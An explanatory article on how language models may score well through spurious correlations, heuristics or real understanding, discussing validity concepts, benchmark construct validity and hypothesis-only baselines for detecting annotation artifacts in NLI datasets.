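# Spurious correlations, heuristics and true language understanding: telling apart the reasons a language model succeeds

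## Three reasons a language model can give the right answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns of language from large amounts of text. Researchers usually judge such a model by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This count doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. It may have learned an accidental pattern in the data, such as a signature that appears only under favourable reviews. It may follow a rule of thumb that usually works. Or it may combine the meanings of the words, which is what most people would take a high score to mean. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, and called the three possibilities spurious correlations, reasonable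 heuristics and true language meaning. Models of all three kinds can get the same score but behave quite differently on new text.

### The tasks and the models

Much of the discussion concerns two tasks. One is sentiment analysis, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as extracting the positive or negative attitude that a writer expresses toward something. In its simplest form, a program reads a review and chooses between two labels, or answer categories, "positive" and "negative".

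Developers usually build such a program from examples. They collect texts that people have labelled and normally split them at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the program until it reproduces the training labels, and the developers then report how often it labels the test texts correctly. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) observe in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers commonly required only that the test texts differ from the training texts.

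Any feature of a text from which a program could predict the label is a cue, whether or not the program ought to use it. Reviews are full of cues: "great", "awful", "pathetic". Jurafsky and Martin work through a classifier, called naive Bayes, that uses word counts and ignores word order altogether. It learns from five miniature film reviews, three negative and two positive. For each class it multiplies the share of training reviews in that class by an estimate of how often each word occurs there, and it picks the class with the larger product. For the new review "predictable with no fun" the products are

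- negative: $\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{2}{34}\times\frac{2}{34}\times\frac{1}{34}\approx 6\times10^{-5}$
- positive: $\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{1}{29}\times\frac{1}{29}\times\frac{2}{29}\approx 3\times10^{-5}$

The three fractions after the first stand for "predictable", "no" and "fun". The method adds one to every count so that an unseen word does not reduce the product to zero, and it drops "with", which does not occur in the training set. The classifier correctly answers "negative", but it treats "no" and "fun" separately. "No" counts against the film because one negative training review contained "no surprises", and "fun" counts in its favour. The phrase "fun, with no predictable twists" contains the same three known words, so it gets the same two products and is also classified as negative.

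The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The premise "The children are playing football in the park" entails "The children are outdoors", contradicts "The children are asleep" and is neutral towards "The children are brothers". *Lost in Inference* (2024) recounts that NLI became a popular way to evaluate whether models understand language because entailment and contradiction are central to much of what sentences mean.

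The models come in two main kinds. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an example of the older kind. It first learns to predict hidden words in several billion words of running text. Developers then add a small classifying layer and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. A newer large language model usually needs no fine-tuning; the user describes the task in a prompt. For example, an NLI prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines each of the three labels in a sentence ("entailment" means that the hypothesis is "most likely true given the premise") and asks for a one-word answer. Other prompts, such as those in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), also include a few solved examples.

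This difference affects how researchers look for the reason behind a score. They can search a fine-tuned model's labelled training set for accidental patterns because it is a finite file. A prompted model's habits may come from a vast body of text that its developers have not disclosed. That text may even include the test questions, so that the model reproduces memorised answers. Elangovan and colleagues raise this possibility, which fits none of their three categories well. They also cite findings that irrelevant features of a prompt can change a large model's accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

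### The three definitions

Elangovan and colleagues use *spurious correlation* to mean a surface pattern "with little or no linguistic backing" that depends on the peculiarities of a particular sample. A surface pattern is something a program can detect without interpreting the text, such as the presence of a word or the length of a sentence. In their example, a program searches biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein modifies another, and the pattern is the distance in the text between the two protein names.

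*Heuristics* are also surface patterns, but "plausible" ones that "may generally work" even if the model has no deeper grasp of the text. For example, a model may learn to treat the word "good" in a review as a sign of a positive opinion. The rule is reasonable because people mostly use "good" to praise things, but it fails under negation ("not a good film") and sarcasm.

*True language understanding*, called "oracle true language meaning" in the paper, covers the meanings of individual words and how those meanings interact, as far as the task requires. "Oracle" is a common machine learning term for an ideal assumed for comparison. The definition is more modest than its name because it is limited to the task, so a model could meet it for film reviews and still be very bad at understanding contracts.

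The distinction occupies one short passage in the paper's discussion section, with no procedure for measuring which category a model belongs to. "Little", "plausible" and "generally" are matters of degree, and the passage sets no thresholds for them.

A standard technique from sentiment analysis shows how hard it is to separate heuristics from understanding. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers often handle negation by adding the prefix "NOT_" to every word between a negating word and the next punctuation mark. "Didn't like this movie" then contains the new word "NOT_like", which the classifier can learn to count as negative. With this rule, a classifier can handle "not a good film". It has, in a sense, taken account of how one word acts on another, but the rule still looks like a heuristic rather than comprehension. In "not only good but moving", for example, it would wrongly mark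 both "good" and "moving" as negated. Developers could keep adding rules to fix such errors, and the definitions don't specify when a collection of rules would become understanding.

### Three toy classifiers

Elangovan and colleagues illustrate the danger of a spurious correlation by imagining two sentiment models. A deep learning model scores over 90%, and a simpler one, which looks for words such as "great" and "mediocre", scores 75%. But the deep learning model has been relying on the signature "from org-A", which is a worse reason for its answers than the words the simpler model looks for.

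In an invented variant with three contestants, a firm that sells kettles collects short messages from customers. All the favourable messages happen to contain the word "good" and to have come through one shop, whose mail software adds the line "Sent via Northgate". None of the complaints contains the word or the line. The firm splits the messages at random into a training set and a test set.

The first classifier answers "positive" if it finds the Northgate line and "negative" otherwise. The second does the same with the word "good". The third uses the words and their arrangement to work out what the customer thinks of the kettle. All three score 100% on the test set, and would do so on any further messages from the same collection. Somebody then writes six new messages that are not from that collection.

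| Message | Correct label | Signature reader | "Good" spotter | Meaning composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary test set* | *both labels* | *100%* | *100%* | *100%* |
| 1. A good kettle. | positive | negative (wrong) | positive | positive |
| 2. The lid broke in a week. Sent via Northgate | negative | positive (wrong) | negative | negative |
| 3. Not a good kettle. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
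| 4. Oh good, another kettle that leaks. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| 5. Boils fast and never leaks. Sent via Northgate | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | positive |
| 6. I would buy this kettle again. | positive | negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) | positive |
| *Correct out of six* | | *3* | *2* | *6* |

The totals in the last row are a poor guide to how good each rule is. The signature reader scores higher than the "good" spotter, even though its rule makes less sense. A test designed to catch one shortcut can also miss another. If a tester worried only about negation and sarcasm had used only messages 3 and 4, the signature reader would have got full marks, because neither message contains the Northgate line.

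The pattern of mistakes is more informative. The signature reader fails on messages 1, 2 and 6, exactly those where the signature does not match the opinion. The "good" spotter fails wherever the word does not match the opinion, on messages 3 to 6. Grammar and a dictionary are not quite enough for the meaning composer to interpret message 4. It also needs the information that a leaking kettle is bad news and that people say "oh good" about bad news.

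However, the six adversarial sentences make the heuristic look weaker than it is. Suppose the firm now receives ordinary messages through other shops, so no message carries the Northgate line. The model that relies on the signature answers "negative" every time, so its accuracy equals the share of messages that are complaints. The model that looks for "good" misses praise in other words and gets the occasional "not good" wrong, but it is still right wherever people use "good" in the normal way, as praise.

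### What the third category adds to shortcut learning

The idea that a model may succeed by an unintended route is older than the three-way distinction. Its best-known general statement is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Animals use shortcuts too. The paper describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

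Their demonstration uses a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout so that position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. These rules give the same answers on all pictures of the same kind, so testing on such pictures can't show which one the network learned, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right one.

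Geirhos and colleagues arrange rules in nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass a test on similar data. Among the rules that pass, the intended solution still works on data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution data), but shortcuts do not. This gives two categories, and the signature reader and the "good" spotter fall into the same one.

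Elangovan and colleagues' third category divides that side in a way that is useful in practice. A developer who finds that a model relies on signatures should distrust the whole result and repair the data. If the model relies on the word "good" instead, the developer has a crude but working product and can ask how often customers negate the word or joke. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that a model built on words like "good" may be internally valid, meaning that its score has a legitimate cause within the experiment.

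A drawback of the three-way division is that it depends on two human judgements. The first, which a two-way division also requires, is which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder", and people can seldom write down the intended solution to a complex problem. The second is which surface patterns have a decent basis in language, and researchers do not draw that line uniformly. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), sorts features into useless, robust and non-robust, with no separate category for heuristics. It describes a model's reliance on words shared between a question and a passage as a spurious correlation in one sentence and as a heuristic shortly afterwards.

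The kettle classifiers' rules were known from the start, but researchers studying a real model have mainly its answers to go on, and the model may use more than one rule. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on newly written NLI items. Some items imitated the style of MNLI, a popular benchmark whose hypotheses contain telltale words, while others avoided the best-known of those cues. When the researchers deleted every noun, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others, and all eight did better on the MNLI-style items. Yet with the sentences intact, they answered 93–98% of the items without the best-known cues correctly. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, so the gap may not be due to the cues alone. Still, the same models seem able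 both to use cues and to draw the inference without them.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success equally well. The advice is a sound guard against wishful thinking, but a shortcut that could explain a score may not have produced it, and on an ordinary benchmark the shortcut and the ability lead to the same score. Interpreting a score of 90% therefore requires asking how much of it each explanation accounts for, and what evidence would distinguish between them.

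## What a test score can and cannot show

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients recover after taking a new drug, because some would have recovered anyway. Suppose 400 people with migraine join a trial. A computer picks 200 of them at random to take the drug (the treatment group), and the other 200 take a dummy pill (the control group). After three months, 120 people in the treatment group have fewer attacks, compared with 80 in the control group. Because the split was random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so the drug is the most likely reason for the difference.

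The conclusion could still be wrong. If the nurses knew who was taking the real drug and recorded those patients' attacks more leniently, the record-keeping may have produced the difference. The conclusion would then lack internal validity, because the supposed cause did not produce the effect within the experiment. Or the drug may really have helped these 400 people, all under 50, but may do little for older patients. The claim that it works for migraine sufferers in general would then lack external validity, because the result does not carry over from the study population (the people the researchers chose to study) to everyone who might take the drug.

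Elangovan and colleagues apply both terms to language models. The effect is the model's score, and the cause should be that the model "has learned the right aspects of the language". The texts and the people who label them take the place of the patients. Internal validity comes first because there is no point in asking how far a result extends if it is unsound within the experiment. Starting there is also practical, since developers have much more control over their own data and training than over the texts that users will send.

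### The signature and the unfamiliar word

Their example of an internal failure is the signature case mentioned earlier, in which a deep learning model outscores a simpler, word-based one by relying on the marker "FROM-ORG-A". The researchers in it collect 500 emails from customers of organisation A and 500 from customers of organisation B. Organisation A gives better service, and its customers' emails contain the marker. The code works, and a significance test confirms that the gap between the two models is not luck, but the researchers wrongly conclude that the deep learning model is better at sentiment analysis.

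In an invented example, 460 of A's emails are favourable and 450 of B's are unfavourable. A model that reads only the marker is then right on $460+450=910$ emails out of 1,000, or 91%. As with the kettle messages, a random split into training and test sets doesn't expose this reliance on the marker. The significance test doesn't either, because it only checks whether chance could explain the score.

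The example of an external failure is a model that links words such as "good" to praise. It may be internally valid but still do badly when reviewers use a newer term such as "heartwarming". Training on more recent reviews would teach it the missing word. The email failure needs a different repair, because the marker would be just as useful in another thousand emails from the same two organisations.

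By the paper's definitions, though, a model that links "good" to praise is following a heuristic. If that model counts as internally valid, internal validity distinguishes spurious correlations from heuristics and understanding, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Elsewhere the paper uses a stricter standard, under which an internally valid model must have learned "core linguistic strategies" for the task. A list of favourable words hardly meets that standard. The paper doesn't settle which standard applies.

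Elangovan and colleagues propose six checks on internal validity:

1. How many spurious correlations and wrong labels do the training and test data contain?
2. Are the training data varied and plentiful enough for the model to learn the right features?
3. How well does the training procedure withstand spurious correlations and wrong labels?
4. Did attempts to explain the model's decisions reveal that it relies on spurious correlations?
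5. Are the experiments well designed and reproducible?
6. How good is the test set at verifying what the model has learned and exposing its weaknesses?

They concede that the first four are hard to answer, because the datasets are large, the tools are weak and neural networks are difficult to interpret. Reproducibility would not have helped the email study, which would give 91% every time anyone repeated it. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on the test set, which they can improve even without access to the model's internals. The checks have no pass marks, so they are more useful for planning a study than for certifying one.

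### Saying which texts the score is about

External validity requires a population, the full set of texts to which the result is supposed to apply. In a drug trial, the population might be everyone with a certain disease, perhaps within one country. For a sentiment model, it might be film reviews on IMDB, though someone still has to decide which languages to include and whether to count reviews of television series. Elangovan and colleagues point out that GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, has no clearly defined population, so it is unclear what a GLUE score describes beyond performance on GLUE itself.

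Calling test data "out-of-distribution" explains little about a poor score unless the developers have specified the population of texts the model is meant to handle. Suppose a model scores 90% on IMDB reviews and 70% on restaurant reviews, and its developers give this explanation. If they had always offered the model for IMDB reviews only, the explanation is fair, and the model hasn't failed at its intended task. If they had offered it for English reviews of any kind, restaurant reviews belong to the population, and the training data did not represent it properly. If they never specified a population, they have only restated that the model did worse on different texts.

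Elangovan and colleagues add that nobody has a formal definition of out-of-distribution text or a comprehensive way to detect it, so almost any text can qualify and the explanation is nearly impossible to refute. The explanation can also hide a fault in the model itself. The developers of the email model could call every email from a third organisation out-of-distribution and never discover the marker. Elangovan and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a model they trained to find relations between proteins.

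Medicine is an imperfect model here. *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* notes that clinical studies, too, often do not describe their target population explicitly. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* examined prospective studies published in 2022 and 2023 in the four medical journals with the highest impact, and found that about half generalised beyond the people they had studied. Most of the articles reported nothing that would justify doing so.

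Another clinical paper, *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*, distinguishes generalising to other patients from generalising to other situations, such as different staff or a different treatment routine. For a language model, the equivalents are other texts and other ways of using the model. The way a model is used matters when it is prompted, because irrelevant details of the prompt can change its accuracy a great deal. A full description of the population would therefore cover the prompts as well as the texts.

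### Three claims that a score might support

People who quote the same score may be claiming that the model is accurate on one particular source of text, that it is accurate on typical texts of some kind, or that it has a linguistic skill. The table gives the claims that each of the three categories would support if we knew it was the reason for a high score.

| Reason for the high score | "Accurate on this source of text" | "Accurate on typical texts of this kind" | "Has the linguistic skill" |
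|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Yes, while the source stays the same | No | No |
| Heuristic | Yes | Yes, if typical texts seldom break the rule | No |
| True language understanding | Yes | Yes, unless typical texts need words or knowledge that the model lacks | Yes, as far as the task requires |

The email model illustrates the top row. It classifies emails from organisations A and B with 91% accuracy, and a manager who only wants a rough count of complaints from them could use it. But that accuracy depends on conditions outside the model. If A's service gets worse and half of its next 500 emails are complaints, the model is right on only $250+450=700$ of 1,000 emails, or 70%. If A's service stays good but its staff remove the marker, the model treats every email as a complaint and is right on $40+450=490$, or 49%.

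Suppose a shop tests a model that follows a heuristic, a word list, on 1,000 randomly chosen customer reviews. In 900 of them, customers use words such as "good" and "awful" in the ordinary way, and the model gets 830 right. In the other 100, they negate the words or use them sarcastically, and the model gets 20 right. Its overall accuracy is 85%, and the shop can expect about the same on next month's reviews if its customers keep writing the same way. But the model cannot interpret negation and sarcasm, since it gets four out of five such reviews wrong. This is not visible in the overall accuracy because such reviews are rare.

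The shop doesn't need to know how the model works in order to trust the 85%. With 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{1000}}\approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points, whatever produced the answers. The reasoning is that of an opinion poll and involves no claim about causes. So the rule that internal validity must come first is too strong for a plain claim about accuracy, provided that the sample is random and the population doesn't change. The rule becomes important when the texts change, because only the reason for the score gives any indication of whether it will survive.

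### Can a model be internally invalid?

Elangovan and colleagues write that spurious correlations make a model "internally invalid". This doesn't quite fit the meaning of the term in the tradition it comes from. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, and the standard modern account is *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of Shadish, Cook and Campbell's textbook on experiments (2002). They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Designs and methods don't have it, because the same design can support a good inference in one case and a bad one in another. Strictly speaking, they say, it is wrong to call even a randomised experiment internally valid, although they allow themselves to do so as shorthand.

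By the same reasoning, "valid" describes a conclusion about a model rather than the model itself. The email model classifies current emails from A and B with 91% accuracy and beats the word-based model on this test. These results do not establish that it is better at recognising customers' opinions. When Elangovan and colleagues introduce the example, they likewise ask whether the researchers' *conclusion* is internally valid.

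"Internally invalid model" is reasonable shorthand for a warning, since a model that depends on a signature supports few claims that anyone would care about. But if the word-list model is called "valid", a reader may assume that every claim about it is valid too, including the claim that it understands reviews. Writing the claim out in full avoids this.

### Why construct validity fits better

Shadish and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity, which correspond to four questions about an experiment:

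- statistical conclusion validity: do the supposed cause and effect really vary together, and how strongly?
- internal validity: did one cause the other?
- construct validity: do the names that the researchers give to the things they studied fit those things?
- external validity: does the causal relationship hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures?

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to subtle signals from the people asking the questions, who unintentionally showed him when to start and stop tapping. Hans did tap the right numbers, but people were wrong to describe this as arithmetic.

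The email study contains the same mistake. The researchers replaced one model with another, kept the emails the same, and saw the score rise from 75% to over 90%. The change of model clearly caused the rise, so that inference has internal validity in the original sense, even though the new model relied on a marker. Shadish and colleagues explain that an experiment tests a treatment as a whole package, so a trial of psychotherapy tests the diplomas on the wall along with the conversation. In the same way, the deep learning model's use of the marker was part of the package the researchers tested. Their mistake was to call what they measured "sentiment analysis".

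The failure is therefore one of construct validity. Shadish and colleagues explicitly exclude from internal validity the question of whether researchers measure what they think they measure. The clinical framing doesn't fit even if we treat "understanding" as the drug. Nobody gives understanding to one copy of a model and withholds it from an otherwise identical copy, so an ordinary test has no equivalent of the control group.

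Construct validity also covers the difference between heuristics and understanding, which has no clear place in the clinical terms. A test with hardly any negated or sarcastic reviews leaves out part of what "understanding opinions" means, a defect psychologists call construct underrepresentation. A word list can do well on such a test even without a bug, leak or stray signature.

The clinical framing is still useful because it makes researchers specify a population, which is easy to forget when talking only about constructs. It also includes the idea of a control, which Elangovan and colleagues want to adapt by pairing each test item with a slightly altered version. Internal validity in its strict sense applies again once researchers intervene. If they delete the marker from every email, change nothing else and find that accuracy falls from 91% to 49%, they have good evidence that the marker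 was producing the answers. Controlled experiments like this are one of the better ways to resolve the doubt about the test, even though that doubt is better described as one about construct validity.

### What benchmark builders report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the builders of benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered a set of questions about each one.

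The results are relevant to all three claims in the table. Showing that a model is accurate on typical texts ideally requires a random sample of them, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their questions. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of questions that happened to be easy to obtain, and 27.0% consisted partly of such questions. These questions can differ systematically from typical ones. For instance, the writers of exams that forbid calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles harder numbers.

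Even the claim that one model beats another on a given test often lacks statistical support. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

To support a claim about a skill, a benchmark's builders first have to define the skill. Most (78.2%) did define what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of something with no agreed definition. Just over half of the builders (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured it. The reviewers were fairly generous about what counted as evidence, and included cases where the builders only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

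These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such moderate disagreement would not raise the 16% to a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Measuring only the intended skill matters for low scores as well as high ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) demanded answers in a particular format, and a model that has the skill may lose marks for getting the format wrong.

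Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators attribute the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. This is the approach of Shadish and colleagues, which judges each inference separately. The score supports a claim about school mathematics more strongly than one about logical reasoning.

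When two tests disagree, it may be unclear which of them lacks construct validity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established tests of reasoning and language understanding had difficulty with tasks in constructed languages. The authors consider that their tasks might measure something else, but think it more plausible that at least some of the established tests don't require the abilities they are named after. The argument assumes that much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction sensitive to meaning. Someone who rejects that assumption could conclude instead that the constructed-language tasks lack construct validity.

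### Checking a test against other tests

Psychologists can't observe reasoning or anxiety directly either, and they have developed ways to check whether a test measures such traits. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The causal account requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. The inferential account requires evidence that supports how people interpret and use the scores. The nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers for language models, defines an ability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations among abilities and observable results.

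In practice, researchers would start with the network and then build the tests. They might expect reasoning to correlate with working memory, for example, and to be independent of emotional intelligence. Next, they would write tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. Then they would check whether the scores of many models follow the expected pattern. If they don't, either the tests or the network could be at fault, and there is no simple rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

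Freiesleben's objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. That may be so, but the three-way distinction is itself about what caused the score, and a network of correlations can fail to show that. Suppose three sentiment tests all consist of ordinary reviews. The same heuristic, a word list, will work on all three, so their results will agree. The network becomes informative only when it includes a test on which the heuristic fails, such as one full of negated opinions. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with the network would not meet the causal account's standard.

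Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the statistics behind such checks to 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The basic equation is

$$\mathbf{x}=L\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{e}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists one model's scores, $\mathbf{f}$ lists a few hidden abilities, $L$ gives how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $\mathbf{e}$ is error. If the tests measure distinct abilities, each test should depend mainly on its own ability. Instead, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns concludes that this apparent general ability is largely a proxy for model size.

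To correct for this, Kearns built a version in which size influences the hidden abilities, and also rescaled the scores. The largest factor's share fell to 41%. It also fell to 41% when Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, so the rescaling seems to have caused the drop. The new version predicted results on a left-out test better than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance ($p=0.637$). The study provides good evidence that size confuses the measurement of abilities, but weaker evidence that this correction solves the problem.

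*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Whether two benchmarks used the same answer format (multiple choice, exact matching or marking by another language model) predicted their agreement better than whether they were supposed to measure the same thing. The analysis does not control for general ability, so reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could measure different things and still agree because stronger models do better on both. But general ability is hard to use as an explanation for the effect of format, which suggests that some of what a benchmark measures is skill at a type of exam.

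A test can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. When Desai and colleagues compared 53 models, the ranking by BBQ accuracy was more like the rankings from reasoning tests than those from other bias tests. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information. The comparison suggests that differences in reasoning account for much of the variation in scores, but it doesn't show why any particular model answered "John".

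## Finding the cues a model may be using

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers have to name a cue, then find out whether it predicts the label in the data and whether the model uses it. A cue can predict the label even if the model doesn't use it. In MNLI, for example, hypotheses that contain "never" or "not" contradict their premises more often than other hypotheses do. A model trained on MNLI could rely on these words, but it could also have learned to compare the hypothesis with the premise.

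### Hiding the premise

NLI data is unusually simple to check for cues. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence should not be enough to work it out. For example, you can't tell whether "The children are asleep" is a contradiction without knowing the premise. If a classifier given only the hypotheses does much better than guessing, the hypotheses must contain cues. Researchers call this classifier a hypothesis-only baseline, which is a type of partial-input baseline.

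Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). The makers of SNLI had shown photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false for each caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

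The cues seem to come from how people write when they need a sentence quickly, which is why Gururangan and colleagues call them annotation artifacts. A worker who has to contradict a caption about an activity can write that the person is sleeping, or that nobody is there. To write something that might be true, the worker can add a reason or an adjective, so "because" and "tall" suggest the label "neutral". To write something that is certainly true, the worker can make the caption vaguer by changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

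Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural classifier that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. It beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI, and did no better on the other four. Relative to that baseline, the largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses from scratch. Datasets built in other ways also contained artifacts. The makers of one dataset made hypotheses by automatically swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps left sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled "entailed" and found that 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled "not entailed".

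Poliak and colleagues' classifier saw only the hypotheses, yet it scored 86.6% on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, where always choosing the most common label would score 65.4%. The hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Many of the classifier's correct answers reflect the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, rather than an accident of how the hypotheses were written. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different category of bias, and it is closer to knowing what words mean than to a spurious correlation. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that a model could succeed without the premise, but it doesn't show that the cues are unrelated to meaning.

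A low score from a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The classifier can't detect this cue because it isn't given the premise.

### Cues in newer data

Such cues also appear when language models, rather than hurried workers, write the sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI workers' instructions and a third of the SNLI training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only versions of BERT on the sentences these models wrote. The BERT classifiers scored 96% on GPT-4's sentences, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human sentences for the same captions.

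The models repeated themselves far more than the workers did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's sentence pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so wrong labels do not explain the result. The models' hypotheses also contained some of the same cues as the workers'. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on other human-written ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a model on fresh data, because the new data can contain the old cues in a stronger form.

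NLI is not the only task affected. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models, on subjects from spatial reasoning to law. They trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in the questions, or on measures such as readability, and tested them on questions that they had held back. The number of possible answers varies between benchmarks, so they reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

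$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreement between two sets of labels, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If a classifier gets 80% right on a benchmark where 50% is expected by chance, kappa is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$.

On nine of the 19 benchmarks, the best classifier had a kappa above 0.2, which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat as the threshold for detectable agreement. On two, a test of spatial inference and one about corporate lobbying, kappa exceeded 0.6. None of these classifiers can reason about space or law, so the benchmarks contain usable cues. But the classifiers learned those cues from some of each benchmark's own answers. A large model that only receives the questions in a prompt cannot do that unless the benchmark or something like it was in its training data, so it may never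 have learned the cues.

### From the data to the model

One way to test whether a model uses a cue is to compare its accuracy on questions with and without that cue. Gururangan and colleagues called a test item "easy" if fastText got it right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" if it did not. They tested three leading NLI models of the time, which were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best of them scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

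We would expect this gap if the models used these cues, but it could also arise because items with an obvious cue are easier to understand. For example, "Nobody is there" plainly contradicts most captions of people. The hard items are also, by definition, the ones fastText gets wrong, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be doing a good deal more than using the same cues.

Pacchiardi and colleagues made the same comparison for 44 large language models. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on questions the simple classifiers had answered correctly. The effect was small, and no p-value was below the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for the number of comparisons. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, partly because the predictable questions may just be easier.

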